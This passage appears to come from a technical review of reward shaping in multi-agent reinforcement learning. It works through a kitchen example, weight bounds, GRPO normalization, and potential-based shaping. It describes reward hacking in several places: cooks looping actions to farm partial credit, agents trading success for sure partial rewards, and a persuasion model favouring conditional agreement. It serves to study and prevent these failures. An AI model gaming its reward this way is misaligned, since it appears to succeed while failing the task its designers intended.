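| Onion into that mixed pot | 0 | 0 | useless |
| Onion into a pot with one tomato, at the invented prices | 30 | 20 | valid but not optimal |

Rewarding every ingredient with 3 points would give 9 points for a mixed soup that is worth nothing. Rewarding only optimal placements is meant to prevent this, but the definition also counts some useless placements as optimal. Adding an onion to a spoiled pot, for example, qualifies because the value stays at zero and so has not fallen. A designer who borrows the definition should also require the placement to be valid. The program also needs a complete list of recipes and their values, which is available for a kitchen but not for many real tasks.

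Yu and colleagues went further in Distant Tomato. In the second of two training stages, a cook earned 10 points for picking up a tomato when its partner was not holding one and some unfilled pot contained only tomatoes. It also earned 5 points for an optimal tomato placement and lost 15 for putting a tomato into an empty pot. They presumably wanted the cook to help finish a partner's tomato soup but not to start one, because onion soup takes less walking.

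The reward for a useful tomato pickup, as worded, fails the repetition test, because a cook could put the tomato on a counter and pick it up again for another 10 points as long as the pot stayed unfilled. Yu and colleagues do not report this happening, and their cooks averaged more than 300 points per episode with human partners, so the cooks evidently did not spend much time on it.

The same experiment shows that a good condition is not enough if agents never meet the situation it describes. Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, prepares a cook for human partners by first training simulated partners with random preferences, such as a strong liking for tomatoes. They compared it with three other methods that used the same subtask rewards. When paired with people, the cooks from Hidden-Utility Self-Play correctly added an average of 1.4 ingredients per episode to pots partly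 filled with tomatoes, while the cooks from the other methods added none. For at least one of those methods, all the training partners had learned to make only onion soup, so its cook had few chances to earn the reward for helping with tomatoes.

### When a fast finish spoils the next stage

Conditions like these work when the designer knows in advance which way of completing a subtask will cause trouble later. Erskine and Lehnert (2020), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage tasks*, looked for a method that lets agents learn this themselves. They built a maze of rooms in a row, with a separate agent for each room that takes over when the previous agent leaves its own. Each room has two exits, and the quicker one leads to a dead end in the next room. The reward in each room rises as the agent moves from left to right, whichever exit it heads for.

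Erskine and Lehnert trained each agent only on the reward for its own room. The agents soon learned to cross a two-room maze, but then got worse at it. At first, the agent in the first room sometimes took the longer route. As it improved at its own subtask, it took the shorter route more often, which left the next agent in a dead end.

Their remedy uses the critic, a network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate the return from a given state and action. Each agent learns to choose actions that score well on a mixture of its own critic's estimate and the next agent's:

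*C* = η*Q*(own) + (1 − η)*Q*(next)

The algorithm first rescales both estimates to lie between 0 and 1, so that neither counts for more just because its numbers are larger. It then weights the estimate for the agent's own subtask by η, the cooperative ratio, and the estimate for the next subtask by 1 − η. Suppose the quick exit scores 1 for the current room and 0.2 for the next, while the slow exit scores 0.8 and 0.9. With η = 0.9, the quick exit has the higher combined score, 0.92 to 0.81. With η = 0.5, the slow exit does, 0.85 to 0.60. The last agent has no successor, so it uses only its own critic.

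Erskine and Lehnert called the method Cooperative Soft Actor-Critic in 2020, after the algorithm they built it on. In 2022 they presented it in a more general form and added a task in which a robot arm has to grasp a peg and insert it into a hole. These are some of the success rates from the 2022 experiments:

| Method | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms | Peg in hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents, η = 0.1 | 100% | 62% | 0% | 11% |
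| Cooperative agents, η = 0.5 | 5% | 6% | 0% | 21% |
| Cooperative agents, η = 0.9 | 6% | 21% | 79% | 40% |
| Separate agents, own subtask only | 54% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| One agent, all subtask rewards added up | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The arm cannot insert the peg fully if it grasps the peg by its thin section. The single agent grasped it there because its combined reward encouraged it to drag the peg to the hole as fast as possible. With separate agents, the first one hovered near the peg without necessarily grasping it. Its reward depended on the distance between the gripper and the peg, so closing the gripper did not increase it. This fails the checking test, because being near the peg is not the same as holding it. Erskine and Lehnert did not test an agent with only a final reward, so these results don't show how one would perform.

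The best ratio depended on the task. With ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the agents solved the two-room maze every time but never solved the four-room maze, where 0.9 was best. Ratios around 0.5 did badly in every maze, although in the example above 0.5 would lead to the right exit. Erskine and Lehnert suggest that the two objectives conflict, and that a policy trained to pursue both equally does neither well. In an experiment with three rooms, they gave each agent its own ratio. The best pair was 0.1 for the first agent and 1 for the second, with a success rate of 78 percent, compared with 54 percent for a shared ratio. But with separate ratios, each extra stage adds another one to tune. A full search over ten values for each of three ratios would mean testing 1,000 combinations.

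The comparison also favours the cooperative method, because Erskine and Lehnert tried nine shared ratios on each task and compared the best one with the other methods. In the three-room maze, only one of the nine did better than an older method, which trains extra policies to move an agent from the end of one stage to a good start for the next. The older method succeeded 50 percent of the time. In the four-room maze, the advantage was clearer, with the cooperative method succeeding 79 percent of the time and the older method 40 percent.

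Each agent also looks only one stage ahead, so a choice in the first room that matters only in the third can still go wrong. The stages must follow a fixed order, so the method would need changes to handle two cooks who fetch onions and dishes at the same time. The designer still has to define a reward for each stage but, where the method applies, does not need to know that one end of the peg is the wrong one.

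### Whether subtasks impose the designer's plan

A list of subtasks implies a plan, and the designer's plan may not be the best one. Erskine and Lehnert objected in 2020 that hand-defined subtask rewards favour the behaviour an expert considers correct and can limit what agents achieve.

Suppose a designer adds 2 points whenever the same cook takes an onion from the dispenser and places it in the pot. In Counter Circuit, cooks who pass onions across the central counter would miss this bonus. If they delivered eight soups by passing and seven by walking around, walking would earn a higher shaped return (7 × 43 = 301) than passing (8 × 37 = 296), despite delivering one fewer soup.

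One response is to reward outcomes instead of methods. Rewarding each onion that reaches the pot, however it got there, treats both plans alike, so passing is again the better plan. *Google Research Football* takes the idea further. A team can score from far out without having had the ball in the regions closest to the goal, so a team that scores also receives any of the ten regional rewards it has not yet collected. Without discounting, an episode with one goal earns 2 points, whichever route the ball took. In the kitchen, the designer could likewise grant any uncollected partial credit when a soup is delivered. This removes the penalty for reaching the objective by an unexpected route, but agents can still collect partial credit for attempts that never reach it.

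Rewarding outcomes slows learning, because broader outcomes are rarer. A designer who rewards only a full pot leaves the cooks free to fill it however they like, but untrained cooks will fill a pot far less often than they drop in a single onion. The rewarded outcome can also leave out something that matters later. The maze agents were rewarded only for how far across the room they were, and they still chose the wrong exit.

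Another option is to use the designer's plan only to get the agents started. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) describes a first phase in which different added rewards, such as a bonus for assists, produce a varied set of football policies. The second phase rewards only scoring, to "avoid any constraint posed on the learned behaviour". The researchers also chose policies by hand between rounds of training, so the study does not show that this second phase alone made the teams better. They warn that others may not be able to reproduce the whole procedure.

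## Setting the weight of subtask rewards against the final reward

After choosing the subtasks and their conditions, the designer must decide how many points each subtask is worth relative to the final reward. A weight that is too large can distort the objective, as in the dish loop, while one that is too small may not speed up learning. For simple tasks, the designer can work out an upper limit on the damage in advance with a short calculation.

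### How much success a weight can cost

Take a task that the agents attempt once per episode, such as making a single soup, and leave out discounting. Success earns *R* points. Partial credit, before weighting, lies between 0 and *B* points per episode. A policy that succeeds with probability *P* and collects *C* points of partial credit on average has a shaped return of

*RP* + *wC*

Write *P*₀ and *C*₀ for the policy most likely to succeed, and *P*₁ and *C*₁ for the policy with the highest shaped return. By definition,

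*RP*₁ + *wC*₁ ≥ *RP*₀ + *wC*₀

Moving the terms around gives

*P*₀ − *P*₁ ≤ *w*(*C*₁ − *C*₀)/*R* ≤ *wB*/*R*

The last step holds because *C*₁ and *C*₀ can differ by at most *B*. Maximizing the shaped return therefore lowers the success probability by at most *wB*/*R*.

With the standard kitchen rewards, which Kang and colleagues also use, *B* is 17 and *R* is 20. The bound is 0.85 at a weight of 1, which is too loose to be reassuring, and 0.085 at a weight of 0.1. In the kitchen of *VS-Bench*, partial credit and delivery are worth 10 points each, so the bound at a weight of 1 is 1 and rules out nothing.

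The risk is usually smaller, because cooks cannot deliver a soup without earning partial credit. If every success earns the full *B*, then *C*₀ is at least *BP*₀, and the bound shrinks to (*wB*/*R*)(1 − *P*₀). At a weight of 1, cooks who could deliver 90 percent of the time would lose at most 8.5 percentage points. The worst case is a difficult kitchen where the best cooks deliver only 46 percent of the time and earn nothing otherwise. Their shaped return is 0.46 × 37, or about 17 points, which is the same as that of cooks who always collect the partial credit but never deliver, so the loss could be the full 46 percentage points. At a weight of 0.1, the worst possible loss is about 8 percentage points.

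All of this depends on *B* being a true upper bound. If a cook can repeat the dish loop 100 times in an episode, *B* is at least 300 and *wB*/*R* is at least 15 at a weight of 1, far above the largest possible loss in success probability, which is 1. The designer would have to cut the weight to about 0.006 to bring *wB*/*R* back to 0.085, and an onion would then be worth less than 0.02 points. Longer episodes allow more loops, so they would require an even smaller weight.

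*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains language-model agents that can hand parts of a task to subagents, and adds a bonus with a weight of 0.4 for subagents that succeed. When the bonus depended on the number of successful subagents, and so had no ceiling, the success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. When it depended on the share that succeeded, which cannot exceed 1, training stayed stable.

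Another safeguard is to make every success worth more than every failure. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, gives a successful team 1 point minus up to 0.25 for the amount of text it generated, and gives a failing team nothing. The standard kitchen rewards also follow this rule, with 37 points for a delivered soup and at most 17 for a failed attempt. But an agent can still score higher by failing when success is uncertain, because a certain 17 points is worth more on average than a 40 percent chance of 37. The *s³* reward avoids this problem by giving nothing for failure, but a team that never succeeds then gets no reward to learn from.

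### A sure partial result or a risky attempt

Suppose a task has five subtasks and the score is

score = λ × (fraction of subtasks done) + (1 − λ) × (1 if all are done, otherwise 0)

The team can follow a safe plan or a risky one. In the safe plan, the cooks stay at opposite ends of a narrow kitchen, where they can fill the pot and put the soup in a dish but cannot reach the serving area, so they always complete four of the five subtasks. In the risky plan, they share the narrow passage and complete all five subtasks with probability *p*, but otherwise block each other after the first onion.

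The safe plan scores 0.8λ. The risky plan scores 1 when it works and 0.2λ when it doesn't, so its average is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.2λ. It has the higher average only if

*p* > 0.6λ / (1 − 0.2λ)

| λ | Score of the safe plan | The risky plan scores higher if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Under the final objective, the risky plan is better at any *p* above zero, because the safe plan never delivers a soup. With λ = 0.9, a team that could deliver half the time would earn more combined reward by never delivering.

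In practice, *p* grows with training. Cooks who have just started to share the passage may succeed one time in ten and could later reach nine in ten. At λ = 0.1, the score favours the risky plan even at the lower rate, so training pushes the cooks towards it, but at λ = 0.5, training pushes them back to their separate ends before they have learned to pass each other.

*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, caps the credit for failure instead. A completed task earns up to 1 point, and a failed one earns 0.3 times the fraction of required actions the agent performed. If we ignore the penalties for long and repetitive attempts, the safe plan would score 0.24, and the risky plan would need to succeed only 19 percent of the time to match it.

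Preferring the safe plan is sometimes right. If the five subtasks are five people to rescue from a flood, the safe plan saves four for certain. The risky plan saves either five or one, and it saves more people on average only if *p* is above 0.75. This is the threshold for λ = 1, and a rescuer who wants to save as many people as possible should use it. By contrast, half-finished soup is worth nothing when the episode ends, unless another pair of cooks takes over and finishes it.

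The designer can ask what the owner would pay if the agents stopped partway. If completing four of the five subtasks is worth 40 percent of the full price and completing one is worth 10 percent, then λ = 0.5 describes the objective correctly, and the threshold of 0.33 is right. The subtask rewards are then part of the objective, so the designer should set them by what the results are worth, even if other amounts would make learning faster.

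### Weights too small to notice

A very small weight keeps the best policy close to the objective, but the agents may not learn from it. Suppose untrained cooks happen to deliver a soup in 10 percent of episodes. The final reward then has a standard deviation of 6 points, and an extra onion in the pot adds 3*w*. If we compared episodes with and without the extra onion, and the onion made no difference to deliveries, we would need 32 episodes of each kind at a weight of 1 for the onion's reward to be twice the standard error of the comparison. At a weight of 0.1, we would need 3,200 of each. Learning algorithms don't run this test, and many reduce the noise by estimating the expected return, but they also need many more episodes to detect a smaller reward.

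A subtask reward can also be too small relative to the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko analysed this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state. If all estimates start at *Q*₀, trying an action for the first time raises its estimate only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)*Q*₀. With γ = 0.99 and a starting estimate of 20, the reward has to exceed 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.05, placing an onion earns 0.15, so the cook's estimate for that action falls after the first attempt and the cook turns to actions it hasn't tried. At a weight of 0.1, placing an onion earns 0.3 and the estimate rises.

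Müller and Kudenko also trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with added rewards calculated from the true value of each position. The agents learned the route quickly when their starting estimates were 0 or 0.01, but with the same rewards and starting estimates of 1 or −1, they had not settled on it after 100,000 steps.

Both errors appear in one experiment from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), although the weight applied to an extra training objective, not a subtask reward. The objective encouraged a language model to use the relevant context while it learned to fix software bugs. On the smaller of two test sets, the model fixed 21.3 percent of the bugs at a weight of 0.001, 24.0 percent at 0.005 and 20.0 percent at 0.01. Compared with ordinary training, the lowest weight made no clear difference and the highest was slightly harmful.

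### How normalization changes the weight

Many algorithms rescale rewards before learning from them, so a subtask reward's effective weight in training may differ from its weight in the formula. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the average reward across these attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages that attempt.

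Suppose we trained the cooks this way in groups of four attempts. In one group, no attempt delivers a soup, and one puts a single onion in the pot. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 3*w*. After division by the standard deviation, the attempt with the onion is 2 units ahead of the others, whether *w* is 1 or 0.001. In another group, one attempt delivers a soup, one puts a single onion in the pot and two do nothing. The attempt with the onion is then 0.17 units ahead of those that do nothing when *w* is 1, but only 0.03 units ahead when *w* is 0.1.

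With a small weight, subtask rewards therefore have almost no effect in groups that include a success, but they have their full effect in groups that don't. This can be useful early on, when the cooks need to learn about onions. But if they rarely complete the task, most groups will contain no success, and lowering the weight will not stop the updates from rewarding the safe plan. The *wB*/*R* bound still describes the best policy under the shaped return, but the algorithm is no longer maximizing exactly that return. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO in general, and shows that the division cancels any factor that multiplies all the pass-or-fail rewards for one task.

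The division also hides the difference between partial and full success. In *GDPO* (2026), by Liu, Dong and colleagues, the simplest example has two attempts and two rewards worth 1 point each. If one attempt earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage for earning one reward as for earning both.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Leaving out the division keeps the original proportions, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this helped when rewards were noisy and close together but made little difference for mathematics problems with a simple right-or-wrong reward. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues left it out while training a small model to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. With the division, 76 percent of its outputs followed that format.

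They propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which raised this figure to 81 percent. *Two is better than one* (2026) does the same because one of its two rewards had larger values, which otherwise gave it about ten times as much influence on the updates as the other. After separate normalization, the weight applies to rewards with the same spread, so it no longer matters that a soup is worth 20 points and an onion 3. A designer who had calculated a safe weight in points would therefore have to recalculate it.

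Even with careful normalization, lowering a reward's weight may not change the agents' priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Staying under the limit was much easier to learn. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and the effect became clear only at 0.25.

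Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate normalization, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The model could already solve many of the problems before training, but for cooks who have never delivered a soup, rewarding onions only after a delivery would remove the help that partial credit is supposed to give.

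### Experiments that vary the weight

Several recent studies train agents with different weights and compare their final success. Most use language models, but the trade-off is the same as in the kitchen. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed, trains a language model to persuade a listener, played by another language model, to agree to a proposal. The final reward depends mainly on the listener's decision: 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A second model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the persuader's strategy.

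The partial credit came from three yes-or-no questions about the listener's attitude, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. After each turn, the persuader earned credit if the answers had moved in its favour and lost credit if they had moved against it. These are the results on 120 new scenarios:

| Reward in training | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
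|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only (weight 0) | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Both, weight 0.5 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Both, weight 1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 28.3% | 7.5% |
| Partial credit only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |

When partial credit had a weight of 1, the persuader changed the listener's attitude as much as at 0.5 but obtained full acceptance far less often. Conditional agreement earned about as much partial credit as full acceptance, because a listener who agrees conditionally has already changed its mind almost completely. The persuader earned the most partial credit by asking about the listener's concerns, but this did not significantly raise the chance of acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, raised that chance the most and earned the least partial credit.

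The *wB*/*R* calculation would not have predicted such a poor result. The persuader could not gain from repetition, because its total partial credit over a conversation depended only on the overall change in attitude. At a weight of 1, that credit could add at most 1 point, while full acceptance earned 2 points more than conditional acceptance. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm divided the final reward by its standard deviation but did not normalize the partial credit, which made the partial credit about three times as influential as the designers' weight implied.

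With a weight of 0, all four of the persuader's attempts earned the same final reward in 21 percent of groups, so the algorithm learned nothing from those groups. At a weight of 0.5, this happened in only 10 percent of groups, and in most of those, partial credit still gave the attempts different rewards. *Bench2Robust* reports a similar benefit from partial credit, without which all attempts earn the same reward on 38 percent of its training tasks.

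The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Liu, Shen and colleagues trained one model per weight, and the table gives the best of the two or three versions of each that they tested on the same 120 scenarios. But the model with a weight of 0.5 was also well ahead when they compared all three after the same amount of training.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained models to operate phone apps and rewarded them for reaching milestones taken from earlier successful attempts. On 116 test tasks, the success rate was 39.7 percent without milestone rewards and 44.0 percent with a starting weight of 0.3, a difference of about five tasks. The success rate stayed high for starting weights up to 0.75 and fell at 0.9. The weight shrank by 1 percent with each round of training, leaving less than a quarter of its starting value after 150 rounds,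 so these results are not for a constant weight.

Other studies found the same pattern, though the best weight differed. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), performance was highest at weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and dropped slightly at 0.5. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that a weight of 0.3 raised the share of exactly correct answers by 7.3 percentage points compared with training on the final answer alone, but that too large a weight made results worse.

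*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) varied the weight of the final reward for success in two tasks, where a simulated robot arm learned to open a tap and to slide a plate. At a weight of 1, a reward for exploring dominated and the arm learned poorly or slowly. A weight of 50 worked well for the tap but made training unstable for the plate, and a weight of 10 worked for both.

These weights are not comparable across studies, because a weight of 0.3 could be large or small depending on how many points of partial credit an episode offers and how the algorithm normalizes them. In each study, a moderate weight did better than either extreme.

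*SLOPE* (2026) adds potential-based rewards, which in theory leave the best policy unchanged, but performance still fell when their weight rose above 1. A large weight can therefore hurt learning even when it doesn't distort the final objective.

Designers need to choose the weight by final success on tasks that the agents have not trained on. Liu, Shen and colleagues would have chosen the wrong weight if they had relied on training results, where a weight of 1 had the highest rate of full acceptance. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), agents that were rewarded directly for their estimated progress collected more and more reward while their success rate fell. A success measure that includes partial results can also be misleading. *NormGym* (2026) scores a two-goal task as half a success if the agents reach only one goal. Adding rewards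 for moving towards the goals raised this score from 10.7 to 39.0 percent for one type of network and from 16.0 to 54.7 percent for another, but a separate measure of joint success did not consistently improve.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A weight that works well for one set of agents may be wrong for another. *OASES* (2026), which trains language models to search for answers, found that the best weight for its intermediate rewards was 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 14 billion.

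Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this problem more systematically in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues suspected that such rewards are often overfitted, meaning they work well with the algorithm and settings the designer used but worse than some alternative reward with different ones.

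Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The objective is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of 200 time steps as possible. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and has to return to the water, so drinking is a subtask. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

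Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, training ten agents for each combination of function and learning settings. They ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With one function, agents went about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

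Part of this disagreement may have causes other than learning. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best under a given reward, and the noise in ten-run averages lowers any correlation. Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times and confirmed that those differences were real.

They then compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by human experts. The best policy under each function was the right one, at least when the food and water were in adjacent corners. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation was still between −0.08 and 0.13. For the remaining pair it was 0.25, and of the 107 functions, both algorithms in that pair did best with the true objective and no added rewards.

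The 30 experts came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a 10-dollar bonus if the resulting agent finished in the top ten. Any of the available algorithms could learn the task from the true objective alone, but 97 percent of the experts added other rewards.

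For many of the reward functions, the policy that earned the most reward did not do the task correctly. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, the hardest layout, only 14 did, so 53 percent of the experts had written a reward function that failed in at least one layout. The first 12 participants worked on a larger grid, and only 4 of them succeeded in the hardest layout, compared with 10 of the other 18.

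Booth and colleagues found that 15 of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts had overfitted their reward. They counted a reward as overfitted if the same expert had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is broad, since the submitted reward could still have been the best one for the algorithm the expert was using. But some of the differences were large. One expert discarded a function that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of the algorithms and submitted one that gave about 1,000.

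The experts' comments help explain the wrong policies. 83 percent of the experts described choosing rewards by ranking how good each state was. One gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative points for the other two states. The agent collects these rewards at every step, so its best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

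Hungry Thirsty is a single small task, and its reward functions cannot give credit for moving closer to the food, so the error rates may not carry over to other tasks. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write one reward that defines the task and stays fixed, and a second to help the agents learn. Designers should retune the second whenever they change the algorithm, as they would the learning rate.

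## Paying for progress without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping is a way to build the second of Booth and colleagues' two rewards, the one that helps the agents learn, so that it can't interfere with the one that defines the task. When the agents move from a state *s* to a state *s*′, they receive an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is the potential, the number that says how much progress a state represents, and γ is the discount factor. Gaining potential usually earns points, and losing it costs points.

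Klassen uses this to fix the example of the bicycle in a row of states. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, the bicycle still gains 3 points for moving forward but now loses 3 for moving back. Going forward and back used to earn it 1 point overall, but now loses it 2, which is the normal penalty for two moves.

### Why the added rewards cancel out

Suppose an episode passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

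(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), so these two terms cancel. The same happens with *s*₂ and every later state except the last. What remains is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the final potential to zero. Either way, the added rewards sum to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agents do.

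The return of every policy that starts from *s*₀ therefore shifts by the same amount. A policy that was 5 points worse than the best is still 5 points worse, so the best policy and the ranking of all the others stay the same, as Skalse and colleagues' strict test requires.

The sum can start at any state. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s*, then its shaped version is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). This shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

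This proof applies to a single decision-maker, such as one program controlling both cooks or one cook with a fixed partner. When several agents learn separately, the corresponding guarantee is that their equilibria stay the same.

### A potential for soup

In the kitchen, let Φ be the partial credit that the cooks have built up towards the current soup. It is 3 for each onion in the pot, 3 more when a cook holds a dish for the soup, and 17 once the soup is in the dish. It returns to 0 on delivery. With γ = 0.99, the cooks earn the following:

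| Event | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First onion | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Second onion | 3 | 6 | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Third onion | 6 | 9 | 2.91 | 0 | 2.91 |
| Dish taken | 9 | 12 | 2.88 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Soup taken from the pot | 12 | 17 | 4.83 | 0 | 4.83 |
| Soup delivered | 17 | 0 | −17 | 20 | 3 |

This works like an advance on wages. Without discounting, the cooks receive 17 of their 20 points early and the remaining 3 on delivery. Under the standard subtask rewards, they would receive the same 17 early and the full 20 on delivery, for a total of 37.

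With discounting, the cooks also lose points while the potential stays the same. *F* then equals −(1 − γ)Φ, a loss of 1 percent of the potential at every step. Waiting with three onions in the pot therefore reduces their reward by 0.09 points per step.

Suppose a cook now takes a dish when Φ is 9 and puts it back on the next step. The reward is 2.88 for taking the dish and −3.09 for returning it, so the discounted total is 2.88 − 0.99 × 3.09, or about −0.18. The cook would get the same total by standing still for those two steps.

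Single steps in such a loop can still produce a shaping reward, as taking the dish does here. Bahrpeyma (2026) therefore warns against saying that the loop produces none, in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee is that going round the loop cannot raise the shaped return relative to the original objective.

### What happens when time runs out

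The kitchen episode ends after 400 steps, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) is not automatically zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that a nonzero potential in the final state can change the policy the agents learn.

To see how, suppose the designer doubles the soup potential, so that a soup in a dish is worth 34. A cook holding one at the last step can deliver it or keep it:

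| Last potential | Deliver | Keep holding |
|---|---|---|
| Kept when time runs out | 20 − 34 = −14 | 0.99 × 34 − 34 = −0.34 |
| Set to zero | 20 − 34 = −14 | 0 − 34 = −34 |

If the cook keeps the potential, holding the soup is better by 13.66 points. If the program sets the last potential to zero, the cook loses all the credit it received in advance, and delivering the soup is better by 20 points, which is the soup's value.

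At the standard scale, with a potential of 17, delivering the last soup is better under both rules. But if the designer adds up the potential of every soup in the kitchen, a pair of cooks that delivers fewer soups can still score higher. Without discounting, the earlier pair that makes seven soups, delivers four and leaves three on the counter would score 4 × 20 + 3 × 17 = 131, while a pair that makes and delivers five would score 100. Setting the last potential to zero lowers the first pair's score to 80, below the second pair's.

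The partial credit in Liu, Shen and colleagues' persuasion experiment had the same weakness, because the persuader kept the credit at the end of the conversation even if the listener had agreed only conditionally.

Müller and Kudenko state that the rule also applies when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Bahrpeyma adds that if the program learns the potential instead of taking it from the designer, the designer has to explicitly set the final potential to zero, because learning will not necessarily make it zero.

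### Whether other added rewards can be safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward must have the potential-based form to guarantee that the best policies stay the same in every environment and with every final reward. This result covers added rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. Any other change to the reward may make a worse policy look best "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

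A reward that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some environments. The standard subtask rewards are not potential-based, but in the invented timetable with the dish loop, the cook still does best to make ten soups when their weight is 1. The designer can check this because the timetable shows how long the loop and a soup each take.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that knowing only that some moves are impossible, such as a cook jumping across the room, is often not enough for a designer to use other forms safely. The potential-based form is still the only one with a guarantee, as long as different actions might lead to any two different next states that might be possible. Knowing how likely the remaining moves are can justify other rewards.

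### A head start for the value estimates

In 2003, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial estimates of the return. Suppose two cooks learn by Q-learning. The first receives the potential-based rewards and starts with every estimate at zero. The second receives only the final reward but starts with each estimate equal to the potential of its state.

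Suppose both cooks add the third onion, moving from a potential of 6 to one of 9. Each moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

- The first cook's estimate goes from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × (2.91 + 0.99 × 0 − 0) = 0.291.
- The second cook's estimate goes from 6 to 6 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 9 − 6) = 6.291.

Both estimates rise by 0.291. If the cooks have the same experiences, their estimates for the actions in a state will always differ by that state's potential. This difference is the same for every action, so both cooks prefer the same one. They also behave identically if they sometimes pick an action at random, as long as the chance of doing so doesn't depend on the size of the estimates.

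In this setting, the potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is. The agent learns faster if the guess is good and has to unlearn it if it is bad. The equivalence is exact when the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The natural choice of potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. As Klassen explains, this would make the best shaped return zero everywhere, which leaves little to learn. A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train anyone, but can try to approximate them. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, losing 1 point per step. One of their potentials was

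Φ = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5

where *n* is the number of subgoals completed and *t* is an estimate of the steps to the goal. An agent that has completed two of the five subgoals therefore has a potential of −0.5*t*.

The soup potential is a reasonable estimate by this standard. If the cooks repeated the earlier 40-step timetable forever and earned 20 points per soup, their expected discounted return would be:

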